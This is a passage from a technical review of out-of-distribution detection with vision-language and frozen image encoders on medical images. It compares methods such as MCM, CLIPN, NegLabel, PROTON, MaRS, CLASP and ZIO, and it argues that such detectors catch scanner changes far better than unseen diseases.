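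Ming and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-1k as the reference set and the same four OOD sets that Zhao and colleagues later used for DINOv2. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, scoring by the largest raw similarity let through 69.1% of OOD images, while MCM let through 42.7%. Ming and colleagues also prove that softmax with a high enough temperature does at least as well as the raw maximum if an OOD image is about equally similar to every class except its best match. For a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the required temperature was about 0.65. In a two-class task, raising the temperature cannot give this advantage because it never changes how the images rank.

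MCM also worked well on photographs when the unfamiliar classes resembled the familiar ones. In a test with ten familiar ImageNet classes and twenty similar but unfamiliar ones (dogs and wolves, for example), its AUROC was 98.7%, compared with 85.6% for a Mahalanobis distance on CLIP's image features. Class names therefore looked promising for medical detectors too.

### Local features and negative text

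Several later methods add information that MCM leaves out. *GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adds features from parts of the image. It compares each patch with the class prompts, applies the softmax to each patch separately, and takes the largest probability over all patches and classes. The final score is the MCM score plus λ times this local score, with λ = 0.5 for photographs of one main object and 1 for cluttered scenes. On ImageNet-1k, the share of OOD images accepted fell from 42.7% to 35.3%.

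GL-MCM is mainly meant to prevent false alarms when a familiar object shares the picture with unfamiliar ones. It does not solve the problem in the table above, because each patch still goes through a softmax. It could even make an unseen disease harder to detect, since a single patch that strongly matches a known class can make the whole scan look familiar.

Another approach is to add text about what the image does not show. Plain CLIP handles such text badly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, gave it pictures of a dog and a cat with prompts along the lines of "a photo without the dog", and it failed to match them correctly. Their method, CLIPN, adds a second text encoder for negated captions. It starts as a copy of CLIP's text encoder, and training pulls each negated caption away from its own image and towards other images. To test a new image with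 vector f, the detector finds the most probable class and compares its ordinary text vector g with the negated one, g_no:

p_no = exp(f·g_no/τ) / (exp(f·g/τ) + exp(f·g_no/τ))

CLIPN labels an image OOD if p_no is above one half, so the user doesn't have to set a threshold. An image that fits none of the classes well can now fit the negated text better. On ImageNet-1k, CLIPN's FPR95 was at least 11.6 points lower than that of seven rival methods.

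This repair takes a lot of training. CLIPN needs pretraining on CC-3M, a large set of captioned web images, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024). A hospital could not get the same effect by typing "no pneumonia" as a prompt. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that CheXagent, a model for chest X-rays, can mistake negated findings for positive ones because the two descriptions share most of their words.

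NegLabel, the method of Jiang and colleagues, avoids negation by using words for other things. It draws candidate nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large lexical database, and keeps the 10,000 that are least similar to the ID class names. With nⱼ as the image's similarity to negative word j, the familiarity score is

S(x) = Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / (Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) + Σⱼ exp(nⱼ/τ))

Suppose we add one negative word to the X-ray example, with a similarity of 0.15 to the pneumonia X-ray and 0.22 to the image that fits neither prompt. At τ = 0.01, the X-ray still scores almost 1, but the other image's score drops to 0.12.

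Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of using so many words by counting matches. If each word independently had a 1% chance of matching a familiar image and a 2% chance of matching an unfamiliar one, 100 words would give about one match for the familiar image and two for the unfamiliar one, and luck could easily reverse that order. With 10,000 words, the expected counts are 100 and 200, and luck would almost never reverse them. The real gain is smaller because related words tend to match together. NegLabel still accepted only 25.4% of the OOD images in the ImageNet-1k test, compared with 29.3% for DINOv2 with kNN.

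The rule for choosing words is a weakness for medical images. The names of other eye diseases resemble "diabetic retinopathy", so the rule would tend to drop "glaucoma" and keep words for furniture or weather. Those words should help the model reject a holiday photograph, but not an image of an unseen disease. A hospital could add disease names by hand, but only for diseases it had thought of.

### Seven models on eyes, lungs and tissue

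Ming, Miyai, Wang, Jiang and their colleagues developed their methods on everyday photographs. Ju and colleagues tested MCM and related scores on medical images. They used three specialist models, FLAIR (eyes), QuiltNet (tissue slides) and MedCLIP (radiology), and four general models (BioMedCLIP, PMC-CLIP, UniMedCLIP and one they call Meta CLIP, which has little medical training). Each test had two in-distribution classes, so the gap formula applies to plain MCM.

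| Images | ID classes | Semantic shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the retina | Normal, diabetic retinopathy | Glaucoma, age-related macular degeneration | Ultra-wide-field photographs |
| Lung tissue | Benign, adenocarcinoma | Squamous cell carcinoma | Colon tissue |
| Chest X-rays | Normal, pneumonia | COVID-19 pneumonia | CT scans |

The ID, semantic-shift and covariate-shift groups had 300 images each, except the ultra-wide-field covariate group, which had 204. The far-shift group had 300 ImageNet photographs. The X-ray test is unfair to text-based scorers in one respect, because COVID-19 pneumonia is a type of pneumonia and the prompt for a known class therefore correctly describes the supposedly unknown disease.

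Ju and colleagues also propose hierarchical prompts, which describe a disease at several levels of detail, including the organ, the type of image and the visible lesions, rather than only naming it. One prompt for diabetic retinopathy includes microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina. GPT-4o wrote the prompts, and clinicians checked them. The hierarchy had five levels for FLAIR. It had three and ten for the other two models, but the paper is inconsistent about which model had which.

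The table shows the AUROC, in percent, for the model that Ju and colleagues judged best at diagnosis in each field, before any fine-tuning. For radiology, that model is UniMedCLIP. "Energy" is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the similarities, a smoothed version of the maximum similarity.

| Model and test group | Maximum similarity | Energy | GL-MCM | MCM | MCM, one level | MCM, full hierarchy |
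|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR, semantic | 40.3 | 39.8 | 52.1 | 53.9 | 61.6 | 66.7 |
| FLAIR, covariate | 42.8 | 43.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 65.6 | 87.7 |
| FLAIR, ImageNet | 73.8 | 71.4 | 74.1 | 76.4 | 52.2 | 82.4 |
| UniMedCLIP, semantic | 44.0 | 43.7 | 54.5 | 53.7 | 67.9 | 71.1 |
| UniMedCLIP, covariate | 62.5 | 58.9 | 66.3 | 75.9 | 79.5 | 82.5 |
| UniMedCLIP, ImageNet | 47.2 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 62.9 | 13.3 | 35.1 |
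| QuiltNet, semantic | 60.9 | 49.9 | 50.3 | 55.9 | 48.6 | 63.0 |
| QuiltNet, covariate | 38.1 | 43.5 | 44.5 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.5 |
| QuiltNet, ImageNet | 83.2 | 84.0 | 55.1 | 51.9 | 69.5 | 59.3 |

Plain MCM scored 53.7% to 55.9% on unseen diseases. With 300 images in each group, a detector guessing at random would score within about 4.6 points of 50% in 95 tests out of 100. FLAIR's and UniMedCLIP's results fall inside that range, and QuiltNet's is just above it.

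Results under covariate shift were also inconsistent. UniMedCLIP separated CT scans from X-rays fairly well, at 75.9%. On average, however, FLAIR scored ultra-wide-field photographs as more familiar than the ID images, and QuiltNet did the same with colon tissue. The QuiltNet result makes sense because both ID labels also fit colon tissue.

Using the raw similarity instead of the softmax retains information about how closely an image matches the prompts overall. In detecting everyday photographs, this raised QuiltNet's AUROC from 51.9% to 83.2% but lowered UniMedCLIP's from 62.9% to 47.2%, so an unfamiliar image does not reliably have low similarity to the prompts.

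The paper's bar chart contradicts parts of this table. The table's MCM values for UniMedCLIP match the chart's values for MedCLIP, while the chart shows 63.0% for UniMedCLIP on semantic shift in X-rays. For QuiltNet on semantic shift, the chart shows 74.4% instead of the table's 55.9%. If the chart is right, plain MCM is better at detecting unseen diseases than the table suggests, and the full hierarchy made QuiltNet worse at detecting them. FLAIR's values are the same in both, so its near-chance result on unseen eye diseases is the most reliable of the three.

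The chart also shows that a model that diagnoses well can still be poor at detecting unfamiliar images. FLAIR separated the two ID eye classes with an AUROC of 94.3%, against 79.6% for UniMedCLIP. On ultra-wide-field photographs, however, FLAIR's MCM score reached only 42.4%, against 95.9% for UniMedCLIP's.

Meta CLIP is the extreme case. It separated normal from diseased eyes at exactly 50% and normal from diseased chests at 46.6%, and its best diagnostic result was 76.0%, on lung tissue. But it detected ImageNet photographs with an AUROC above 99% in all three fields. With two prompts, this means the gap between their similarities was wider on almost every medical image than on almost every photograph. That gap need not have been related to disease. If Meta CLIP gave the same prompt a much higher similarity for every retina, healthy or not, it would fail at diagnosis but still detect a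 photograph of a dog by its narrower gap. In detecting unseen diseases, it scored between 37.6% and 50.0%.

### Longer prompts and scores below chance

In the table, the full hierarchy improves on plain MCM for unseen diseases with all three models, reaching AUROCs between 63.0% and 71.1%. It also raises FLAIR's AUROC on ultra-wide-field photographs from 42.4% to 87.7%. A likely reason for the gains is that the softmax can compare a richer set of descriptions than two class names alone.

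The same prompts lowered UniMedCLIP from 62.9% to 35.1% on ImageNet photographs, and the one-level version lowered it to 13.3%. At 13.3%, an everyday photograph scores as more familiar than an ordinary chest X-ray about 87% of the time, so a hospital that used this score to hold back unfamiliar images would hold back its own X-rays first.

Reversing the score would turn 13.3% into 86.7%, but nobody would know to reverse it without examples of the unfamiliar images. On CT scans, where the same model and prompts scored 79.5%, reversing the score would lower the result to 20.5%.

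Ju and colleagues observed that some medical models put nearly all natural images into one category with high confidence. When a reviewer objected that the gains were not universal, they replied that medical training makes these models less able to recognise natural images, and that covariate shifts matter more in a clinic. The second point is fair, because a hospital can screen out natural images by other means, and Meta CLIP would do it almost perfectly.

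Sensitivity to prompt wording is a more serious problem, because a hospital that has only class names has no OOD images for testing which wording works. Switching from plain prompts to one-level prompts raised FLAIR's covariate result by 23 points and lowered its ImageNet result by 24. On everyday photographs, by contrast, Ming and colleagues found that averaging five prompt templates lowered FPR95 only from 38.2% to 35.2%.

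### Using earlier layers of the encoder

MCM uses only the output of the encoder's last layer, which may have lost details that earlier layers contain. In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) passed the features from every layer through the encoder's final projection to compare each layer with the text prompts. With UniMedCLIP, MCM worked best using early layers on tissue slides and middle layers on brain MRI.

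Since the best layer varies, the user needs a way to choose without OOD examples. Rai and colleagues consider every combination of the last layer with up to three others, which makes 232 combinations for a 12-layer encoder. For each one, they average the layers' MCM scores on every ID image, sort the averages into the B bins of a histogram, and compute the entropy

H = −Σ_b p_b log p_b

where p_b is the share of images in bin b. They choose the combination with the lowest entropy, which is the one whose ID scores are most concentrated. An earlier version of this method, by De la Jara and colleagues, used a single histogram. On brain scans, where there were fewer than 1,000 ID images, changing the number of bins moved the AUROC by up to 19.3 points. Rai and colleagues therefore average the entropy over histograms with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins. The method needs unlabelled ID images as well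 as class names, but no training.

They tested it on the tissue-slide and brain-MRI parts of OpenMIBOOD. The near-shift images for tissue include other species, scanners and tumour types, and the far-shift images for brain MRI include abdominal and heart scans. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Model and test group | MCM | Hierarchical prompts | Layers chosen with one histogram | Layers chosen with five histograms |
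|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniMedCLIP, tissue, near | 50.5 | 40.5 | 29.1 | 54.6 |
| UniMedCLIP, tissue, far | 84.3 | 37.4 | 97.1 | 97.4 |
| BioMedCLIP, tissue, near | 52.7 | 50.2 | 32.1 | 36.4 |
| BioMedCLIP, tissue, far | 46.3 | 84.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| UniMedCLIP, brain, near | 55.2 | 25.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| UniMedCLIP, brain, far | 8.6 | 27.0 | 97.7 | 99.2 |
| BioMedCLIP, brain, near | 90.4 | 85.7 | 50.0 | 97.3 |
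| BioMedCLIP, brain, far | 49.0 | 92.9 | 60.7 | 100.0 |

Plain MCM with UniMedCLIP had an AUROC of 8.6% on heart and abdominal scans, the lowest in any of these tests. This may be because signs of dementia are subtle, so all the prompts fit an ordinary brain scan about equally well and the scan gets a low MCM score. A heart scan may fit one prompt better than the others for reasons unrelated to dementia, and so score higher. Choosing better layers raised the AUROC to 99.2%.

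The gains are very large when the unfamiliar images show another body part or come from another type of scan, such as the CT scans in the brain near-shift. On other tumour types, species and scanners, the method reached 54.6% with UniMedCLIP and fell from 52.7% to 36.4% with BioMedCLIP.

A basic limitation of the selection rule is that entropy describes only how tightly the ID scores cluster, and the OOD scores may fall inside the same cluster or on the side that indicates a more familiar image. Islam and colleagues found only a weak link between low entropy and detection of the tissue near-shift.

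This test also casts doubt on hierarchical prompts, which lowered the AUROC in all four near-shift comparisons but raised it in three of the four far-shift ones. Ju and colleagues had found gains on unseen diseases with every model in their table. The two studies used different prompts and images, so the most likely explanation is again that small differences in wording have large effects.

### Learning prototypes from incoming images

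Instead of better text, a detector can use the images that arrive after the hospital switches it on. PROTON, by Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *PROTON*, starts with MCM and gradually builds its own reference set from unlabelled images. It works as follows:

1. The detector computes the image's feature vector e and its class probabilities.
2. If every class already has at least five stored vectors, the detector compares e with each class prototype μ_c, which is the average of that class's stored vectors, scaled to length one. The prototype score is S_proto = 1 − max_c e·μ_c.
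3. The novelty score is S = −α · MCM + (1 − α) · S_proto. Before the prototypes exist, it is simply −MCM.
4. If the largest class probability is at least 0.7, the detector stores e under that class and discards the oldest vector once there are more than 100.

The weight α lies between 0.3 and 0.7. It falls as the MCM scores of the incoming images vary more, on the assumption that large variation means MCM has become less reliable. The method needs a low temperature, because at τ = 1 two-class probabilities hardly exceed 0.5 and the detector would never store anything. At τ = 0.01, a gap of 0.0085 between the two similarities is enough to trigger storage.

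Das and colleagues tested PROTON with FLAIR on the eye images from Ju and colleagues' benchmark. The AUROC rose from 53.9% to 62.7% on unseen diseases, from 42.4% to 66.3% on ultra-wide-field photographs, and from 76.4% to 84.5% on ImageNet photographs. The researchers' explanation for the ultra-wide-field gain is that these photographs show the same diseases as ordinary ones, so the model classifies them confidently, but their features lie some distance from those of ordinary photographs. The prototypes, they say, detect that distance. The gain on covariate shift was larger for chest images with UniMedCLIP, from 44.7% to 90.4%, and for tissue images with QuiltNet, from 45.3% to 84.2%.

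The size of PROTON's gain over MCM on eye images is somewhat uncertain. Das and colleagues report MCM results identical to those of Ju and colleagues to the first decimal, but describe smaller test groups, with 150 ultra-wide-field and 150 ImageNet photographs. If they copied the older results, PROTON and MCM were not tested on exactly the same images.

Another problem is that the 0.7 rule, which is supposed to keep OOD images out of the prototypes, explains almost none of the gain on ultra-wide-field photographs. Das and colleagues credit it with 3.6 points of that gain, from 62.7% to 66.3%. But with two classes, the larger probability is always at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 lets every image in, and PROTON still reached 66.2% at that setting. If the model classifies ultra-wide-field photographs as confidently as Das and colleagues believe, the rule probably wouldn't exclude them anyway.

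PROTON therefore depends on most incoming images being familiar. Its AUROC on ultra-wide-field photographs was 67.4% when 90% of incoming images were familiar, 58.5% when 30% were, and 50.9% when 10% were. The last figure is still above MCM but no better than chance. Most images at a hospital would normally be familiar. After the hospital replaced its camera, however, nearly every image would come from the new device, and the prototypes would soon represent that device instead.

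Keeping two scores has a further use, because the combination hints at the cause of an alarm. An image that the model classifies confidently but that lies far from every prototype probably has a changed appearance, and staff could take it again. Sorting images into semantic, covariate and far shifts in this way gave a macro-F1 score of 0.70, where 1 would be perfect. (Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false ones and averages the result over the three groups.)

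On ultra-wide-field photographs, the five-level prompts alone scored 87.7%, much better than PROTON, and combining the two gave 88.4%. Detectors that had labelled reference images from the start also did slightly better than PROTON on these photographs. Using FLAIR's own features, kNN scored 70.8% and the Mahalanobis distance scored 68.6%.

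## Do frozen image features detect new scanners and new diseases equally well?

A hospital that has reference images as well as class names can measure how far a new image is from the reference images in feature space. On medical images, this distance detects a new scanner much better than it detects a new disease. The difference is easy to overlook because benchmarks often change the scanner and the disease together and report one average.

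### New tumours on old and new scanners

OpenMIBOOD, a set of benchmarks by Gutbrod and colleagues, has 14 datasets in three groups: tissue slides, gallbladder surgery and brain scans. For each group, the researchers trained a classifier on the familiar images, then applied 24 post-hoc detectors, which compute a novelty score from a trained classifier without retraining it. The classifiers started from generic pretrained weights, but training adjusted every weight to the task, so their features were not frozen.

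Fifteen of the 24 detectors had an average AUROC below 60% on near-shift images. Detectors that used the features generally did better than those that used the class probabilities, the opposite of the pattern on natural images. A Mahalanobis distance on the last layer's features averaged 78.6%. On far-shift images, it reached 100% for brain scans and 90.9% for tissue, but only 51.5% for surgery, although the far-shift images there show bowel polyps and eye operations.

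The best detector, MDSEns, computes a Mahalanobis distance at every layer of the network and sums them with learned weights. It averaged 96.1% on near-shift images and at least 98.5% on the far-shift images of each group. However, it learned its weights from validation data that included OOD images, which a hospital would not normally have.

On the tissue benchmark, MDSEns detected changes in scanner or staining much better than changes in tumour type alone. The benchmark's classifier separates dividing cells from look-alikes and other tissue in crops 50 pixels wide. All the reference crops come from one tumour type, one institute and one scanner. Two test sets keep the tumour type and change the scanner, and MDSEns detected them with AUROCs of 98.6% and 99.8%. Five sets change the tumour type together with the scanner or the staining, and it scored about 99% or more on each. The last two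 sets change only the tumour type, and its scores fell to 71.5% and 73.8%. The average over the seven sets with new tumour types is still 91.8%, because five of them also change the scanner or staining.

With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar crops, MDSEns accepted only 3.6% and 0.8% of crops from new scanners, but 84.1% and 86.9% of crops showing new tumour types from the old scanner. In a pathology laboratory, this detector would hold back nearly every slide after a scanner upgrade but let through most cells of an unfamiliar cancer.

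Gutbrod and colleagues attribute the strong results to the early layers, whose features describe edges, shapes and colours. They cite earlier work in which a simple comparison of image intensities did about as well as features from deeper layers. The last layer alone did poorly on both tasks. A Mahalanobis distance on its features scored 56.9% and 60.3% on the two new scanners, and 63.7% and 52.5% on the two new tumour types.

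Brain scans are an apparent exception, with the last-layer distance detecting unseen strokes at 94.7% and unseen brain tumours at 93.8%. The diseases may have contributed little to these scores, because the scans come from other collections and a change of scanner alone gave 92.6%. The tumours were also no easier to detect than the strokes, although they affect much more of the brain.

### Replacing the task-trained classifier

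Di Salvo and colleagues tested MaRS, their Mahalanobis distance on reconstruction errors, on the same tissue benchmark with a frozen encoder. MaRS reached an AUROC of 93.4% on new scanners, 83.4% on the near-shift sets and 99.98% on the far-shift sets. A normalized Mahalanobis distance on the same features performed about as well, with 92.6%, 83.8% and 99.99% respectively. Differences of about one point mean little because the benchmark has only 251 familiar test crops, from five slides.

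The choice of encoder mattered far more than the choice of score. On new scanners, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 58.6% with the task-trained classifier and 92.6% with the frozen encoder. This comparison is rough because the two studies differ in network type and normalization. But even the kNN score, which already normalizes vectors in its standard form, rose from 58.0% to 90.9%. It seems that training on the narrow task removed most of the information about the scanner from the classifier's last layer, while the frozen encoder kept it.

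The class probabilities did not benefit from the frozen features. When Di Salvo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these features and used its confidence as the detection score, they got 46.7% on new scanners. A residual from principal component analysis reached 92.1%, but ViM, which combines such a residual with the classifier's class scores, reached only 45.8%.

Probably none of this requires a foundation model. The main encoder was a small ViT trained with labels and not specialised for medical images. Di Salvo and colleagues used DINOv3 only in a further check on X-rays and skin images, where MaRS beat the Mahalanobis distance in almost every configuration, however the encoder was trained. The Mahalanobis distance usually performed worse with a larger encoder, probably because a covariance matrix is harder to estimate for more features.

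Two other results support this. MDSEns, which uses the early layers of an ordinary classifier, detected the new scanners even better than MaRS did, though with the help of OOD examples. Islam and colleagues applied a Mahalanobis distance to UniMedCLIP, a medical VLM, and got 80.5% on the near-shift tissue sets, slightly less than the generic ViT. Detecting a scanner seems to depend mainly on whether training has left information about appearance in the features. Using a very large or medical encoder is one way to ensure this, but a small general one also works.

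MaRS's 83.4% score on near-shift tissue is also an average over the seven sets with new tumour types, so it may hide the same split. If the five sets that also change the scanner or staining scored 93.4%, as the scanner shift did, the two that change only the tumour would average about 58%.

The other two tests in the study fit this pattern. With X-rays of adults as the reference set, MaRS scored 94.0% at detecting X-rays of children. This is a covariate shift but not a new scanner. The children's X-rays come from another collection, and children's bodies differ from adults' in size and proportions. In the skin test, the reference set contained only non-melanocytic lesions, and the OOD images showed melanocytic lesions, which arise from pigment cells and include moles and melanomas. Both groups belong to the same collection, and MaRS scored only 59.2%, though this was still the best of the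 nine methods.

### Text similarities from several layers

Islam and colleagues designed CLASP to improve on a plain distance by adding text. MCM reduces an image to its largest softmax probability over the prompts. Two images can share the same largest similarity at every layer but differ in their similarities to the other prompts, so CLASP keeps the similarities to all K prompts at each of L layers, which gives an L × K table for each image.

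Many of these numbers are redundant, so CLASP ranks the layers first. It starts with the last layer and repeatedly adds the layer ℓ with the highest conditional mutual information:

I(ℓ | R) = (1/2K) log ( det Σ_ℓ|R / det Σ_ℓ|R,a )

R is the set of layers already ranked, and a is the last layer's image vector, compressed to 32 numbers. Σ_ℓ|R is the covariance of layer ℓ's prompt similarities given the similarities from R, and Σ_ℓ|R,a is their covariance given both the similarities from R and a. A layer therefore ranks high if its similarities carry information about the image vector that those from R lack.

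CLASP then goes down the ranking and keeps a layer if it adds directions of variation that remain stable when one source group of reference images is left out. It stops at the first layer that adds none, or when it reaches the fixed limit of 32 directions. With UniMedCLIP, it kept layers 3, 8 and 12 for tissue. CLASP combines the prompt similarities from these layers with a 32-number summary of their image features in one vector. For tissue, which had ten prompts, the vector has 3 × 10 + 32 = 62 entries. The novelty score is the vector's squared Mahalanobis distance from a single Gaussian with a shrunken covariance matrix.

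Islam and colleagues call CLASP zero-shot, but it fits this Gaussian to unlabelled reference images, 1,815 of them for tissue. Plain Mahalanobis is therefore a fairer comparison than MCM, which needs only class names. On near-shift tissue with UniMedCLIP, MCM scored 47.3%, Mahalanobis 80.5% and CLASP 87.5%. The test was poorly suited to MCM because the tissue set has only one familiar class, described by ten synonymous prompts, so MCM measured only how much more strongly an image matched one synonym than the others. With BiomedCLIP, CLASP scored 70.6%, below plain Mahalanobis at 73.0%.

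The gain with UniMedCLIP may come mostly from detecting scanners. When a different ranking rule selected only the last two layers, CLASP's AUROC on tissue fell from 87.5% to 78.7%, so early and middle layers mattered, as they did for MDSEns. The average also covers the same seven sets, five of which change the scanner or staining. The prompt similarities alone scored 88.0%. Since the prompts are synonyms, they probably act more as ten fixed directions for measuring the image than as descriptions.

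The chest X-ray test, which includes unseen findings and X-rays of children, separates the two kinds of shift better. The unseen findings come from a source that overlaps with the reference images, so the researchers had to remove duplicates. With UniMedCLIP and two prompts, MCM scored 46.8% on the children's X-rays and 54.2% on the unseen findings. Plain Mahalanobis scored 99.97% on the children's X-rays and 62.0% on the unseen findings, and CLASP raised the score on unseen findings only to 66.4%.

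The following table gives these results as AUROC in percent. The ViT rows, from Di Salvo and colleagues, compare the normalized Mahalanobis distance with MaRS. The UniMedCLIP and BiomedCLIP rows, from Islam and colleagues, compare a plain Mahalanobis distance with CLASP, which uses two prompts in the X-ray rows.

| What changes | Test images | Encoder | Mahalanobis | MaRS or CLASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
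| Appearance | Tissue, new scanners | Small ViT | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| Appearance | Chest X-rays of children | Small ViT | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Appearance | Chest X-rays of children | UniMedCLIP | 99.97 | 99.91 |
| Appearance | Chest X-rays of children | BiomedCLIP | 95.7 | 96.0 |
| Content, mostly with appearance | Tissue, new tumour types | Small ViT | 83.8 | 83.4 |
| Content, mostly with appearance | Tissue, new tumour types | UniMedCLIP | 80.5 | 87.5 |
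| Content, mostly with appearance | Tissue, new tumour types | BiomedCLIP | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| Content | Unseen findings on chest X-rays | UniMedCLIP | 62.0 | 66.4 |
| Content | Unseen findings on chest X-rays | BiomedCLIP | 53.2 | 57.3 |
| Content | Unseen types of skin lesion | Small ViT | 57.2 | 59.2 |

An AUROC of 66.4% is too low for clinical use. CLASP would have to flag 85% of familiar X-rays to catch 95% of those with unseen findings, but only 0.2% to catch 95% of the children's X-rays.

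Text also doesn't seem to have helped CLASP detect unseen findings. It scored 65.4% with eight prompts and 66.5% with its 32-number image summary alone. The improvement over plain Mahalanobis therefore probably comes from compressing the image features and taking them from two layers.

### How much of the image changes

The gap may arise because the two shifts affect areas of different sizes. A new scanner can change contrast, sharpness or colour across the whole image, which moves the features of every patch a little, while a new lesion may change only one patch.

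BiomedCLIP divides an image 224 pixels wide into 196 patches. Suppose the image-level vector were the average of the patch features. A new scanner that shifts every patch by 0.1 would also shift the average by 0.1, while a lesion that shifts one patch by 1 would shift the average by 1/196, or about 0.005. The lesion would move the image-level vector only about a twentieth as far as the scanner does, even though it changes its own patch ten times as much.

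In real encoders, the class token collects information through attention, which can give some patches more weight than others. An encoder could therefore learn to emphasise lesions instead of averaging in this way, so the explanation needs testing.

Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested five frozen encoders in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*. These were the general-purpose DINOv2 and DINOv3, the medical VLMs BiomedCLIP and MedSigLIP, and RAD-DINO, which has the same architecture as the base-size DINOv2 but was trained on about 880,000 chest X-rays. They added small artificial changes to half of the images in three large X-ray collections, then trained a logistic-regression classifier on the frozen features to tell altered X-rays from unaltered ones. This is easier than novelty detection because the classifier learns from labelled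 examples of the change.

The image-level vectors were of little use for detecting small local changes. One change was a faint bright area that imitated a hazy patch in the lung, 64 pixels wide on a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel X-ray. The classifiers detected it with AUROCs between 51.1% and 58.8%. For motion blur over an area of the same size, AUROCs ranged from 52.5% to 77.0%, and DINOv3 and MedSigLIP scored much higher than the other encoders. Averaging all the patch features instead of using the encoder's own summary vector helped only slightly.

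When the classifier received only the patches at the altered spot, its AUROC was at least 99% in every case where the image-level vector had been near chance. This result is hard to believe for the smallest changes. On one collection, a network fine-tuned on a small window around a four-pixel blur reached only 68.5%, while the patch features from every encoder gave at least 99.4%. BiomedCLIP takes images 224 pixels wide, so the blur would be less than one pixel wide when it reached the encoder.

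The paper defines the local average only for altered images. If the unaltered images contributed a different number of patches, the classifier could have learned that difference instead of the blur. This would not affect the image-level results.

The test on real lesions is more convincing. Muthyala and colleagues used 3,543 X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the lesions, and trained image-level classifiers for calcifications, nodules and masses. The AUROC ranged from 60.5% to 66.1% for small nodules and from 68.9% to 85.4% for large ones, depending on the encoder. The median nodule covered 0.19% of the image. Larger lesions were easier to detect in 14 of the 15 combinations of encoder and lesion type, as the explanation predicts.

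The researchers also compared the outlined lesions with random regions of the same size from X-rays without that type of lesion. Image-level vectors gave AUROCs between 56.2% and 86.2%, and the patches inside the region gave between 89.9% and 99.1%. Some of this improvement may come from the classifier recognising lung tissue, since a random region can fall outside the lungs, where a lung nodule cannot be.

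The image-level vectors of RAD-DINO, which was trained on X-rays, scored between 80.1% and 86.2% on the three lesion types, against 56.2% to 72.4% for DINOv2. RAD-DINO did worse than DINOv2 on the artificial motion blur. Training an encoder on X-rays may therefore help it retain more about real lesions without making it more sensitive to small changes in general.

Patch features do not immediately solve the problem, because the classifier had to be given the location to examine. Without that location, a hospital screening for unknown diseases would have to score every patch. If each of 196 patches independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 86% of ordinary images would trigger at least one.

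If the size of the affected area matters, a change in appearance that covers only a small area should also be hard to detect. The surgery videos in OpenMIBOOD offer a rough check. MDSEns scored 84.4% on heavy smoke, which obscures the instruments, but only 45.7% on medium smoke, which often fills only parts of the picture without instruments. Gutbrod and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the classifier, which is trained to name instruments and so learns to ignore the background. Both effects may contribute.

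### Diseases that fill the picture

Lesion size cannot fully explain why new diseases are hard to detect. A skin lesion usually takes up much of a close-up photograph, but MaRS barely detected the unseen lesion types. A new tumour type can alter an entire 50-pixel crop of tissue, but MDSEns still missed most of the crops that came from the familiar scanner.

On X-rays, the image-level vector carries information about some large abnormalities. Using BiomedCLIP, Muthyala and colleagues' classifiers recognised enlarged hearts with an AUROC of 87.7% on a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). When Islam and colleagues tested a Mahalanobis distance on BiomedCLIP's features, it reached only 53.2% at detecting unseen findings from the same collection. The tests differ because the unseen findings are a mixture and may include small lesions, but the gap suggests that a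 novelty score can miss a disease even when the features contain evidence of it.

A likely reason is that heart size already varies among people with normal X-rays, so a Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to the direction that encodes it. A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn that this direction matters. The skin images have the same problem, because the reference set already includes several types of lesion. None of these studies measured these directions, so this explanation is also a hypothesis.

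When Islam and colleagues ignored the correlations between features in CLASP, the AUROC on unseen X-ray findings fell from 65.4% to 58.2%. Some of the evidence for a new disease therefore lies in unusual combinations of features whose individual values are ordinary.

Results on whole pathology slides are more encouraging. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced ZIO, a detector for VLMs trained on pathology. The familiar classes were the two most common types of lung cancer. For each class, ZIO averages the text vectors of several names and prompt templates, then averages the result with the image vector of one example slide. ZIO scores a new slide's familiarity as its largest cosine similarity to these class vectors. Unlike MCM, it does not apply a softmax, so a slide that matches both classes poorly gets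 a low score.

With TITAN, an encoder that produces one vector per slide, ZIO detected breast, colon and pancreatic cancers with AUROCs between 95.1% and 98.8%. For breast cancer, the AUROC was 95.1% on slides from the same collection as the reference slides, and 95.5% and 95.7% on slides from two other collections. The detector must therefore have responded to the content of the slides rather than to differences between laboratories.

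Combining text with an example slide also made the results depend less on which slide was chosen. On breast cancer from the reference collection, the example slide alone averaged 91.4%, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points over 30 random choices. The combination averaged 95.1%, and the standard deviation fell to 3.2 points.

The results also depended on the encoder. CONCH produces a vector for each patch, and ZIO then averages the ten patches that best match each class. The AUROC on colon cancer from the reference collection was 81.2% with CONCH and 98.7% with TITAN.

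The closest test uses other lung diseases, since breast and colon cancers come from other organs. ZIO with TITAN detected benign lung conditions at about 97% and rare lung cancers at 87.0%. The next-best method on the rare cancers, a Mahalanobis distance, reached 79.7%, but Kahya and colleagues computed it from a network they had trained on TITAN's vectors for the two familiar cancers. This training may have removed useful information, as task training seems to have done in OpenMIBOOD. The rare cancers also came from a different collection than the reference slides, so 87.0% may overstate how well ZIO would detect them in slides from the hospital's own laboratory.

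## Can a whole road scene be recognised as unfamiliar?

A driving system has to cope with both kinds of small shift, such as thin fog and a box on the asphalt. In a benchmark for road images presented at the British Machine Vision Conference in November 2025, Keser and colleagues asked whether one feature vector per image is enough to detect both.

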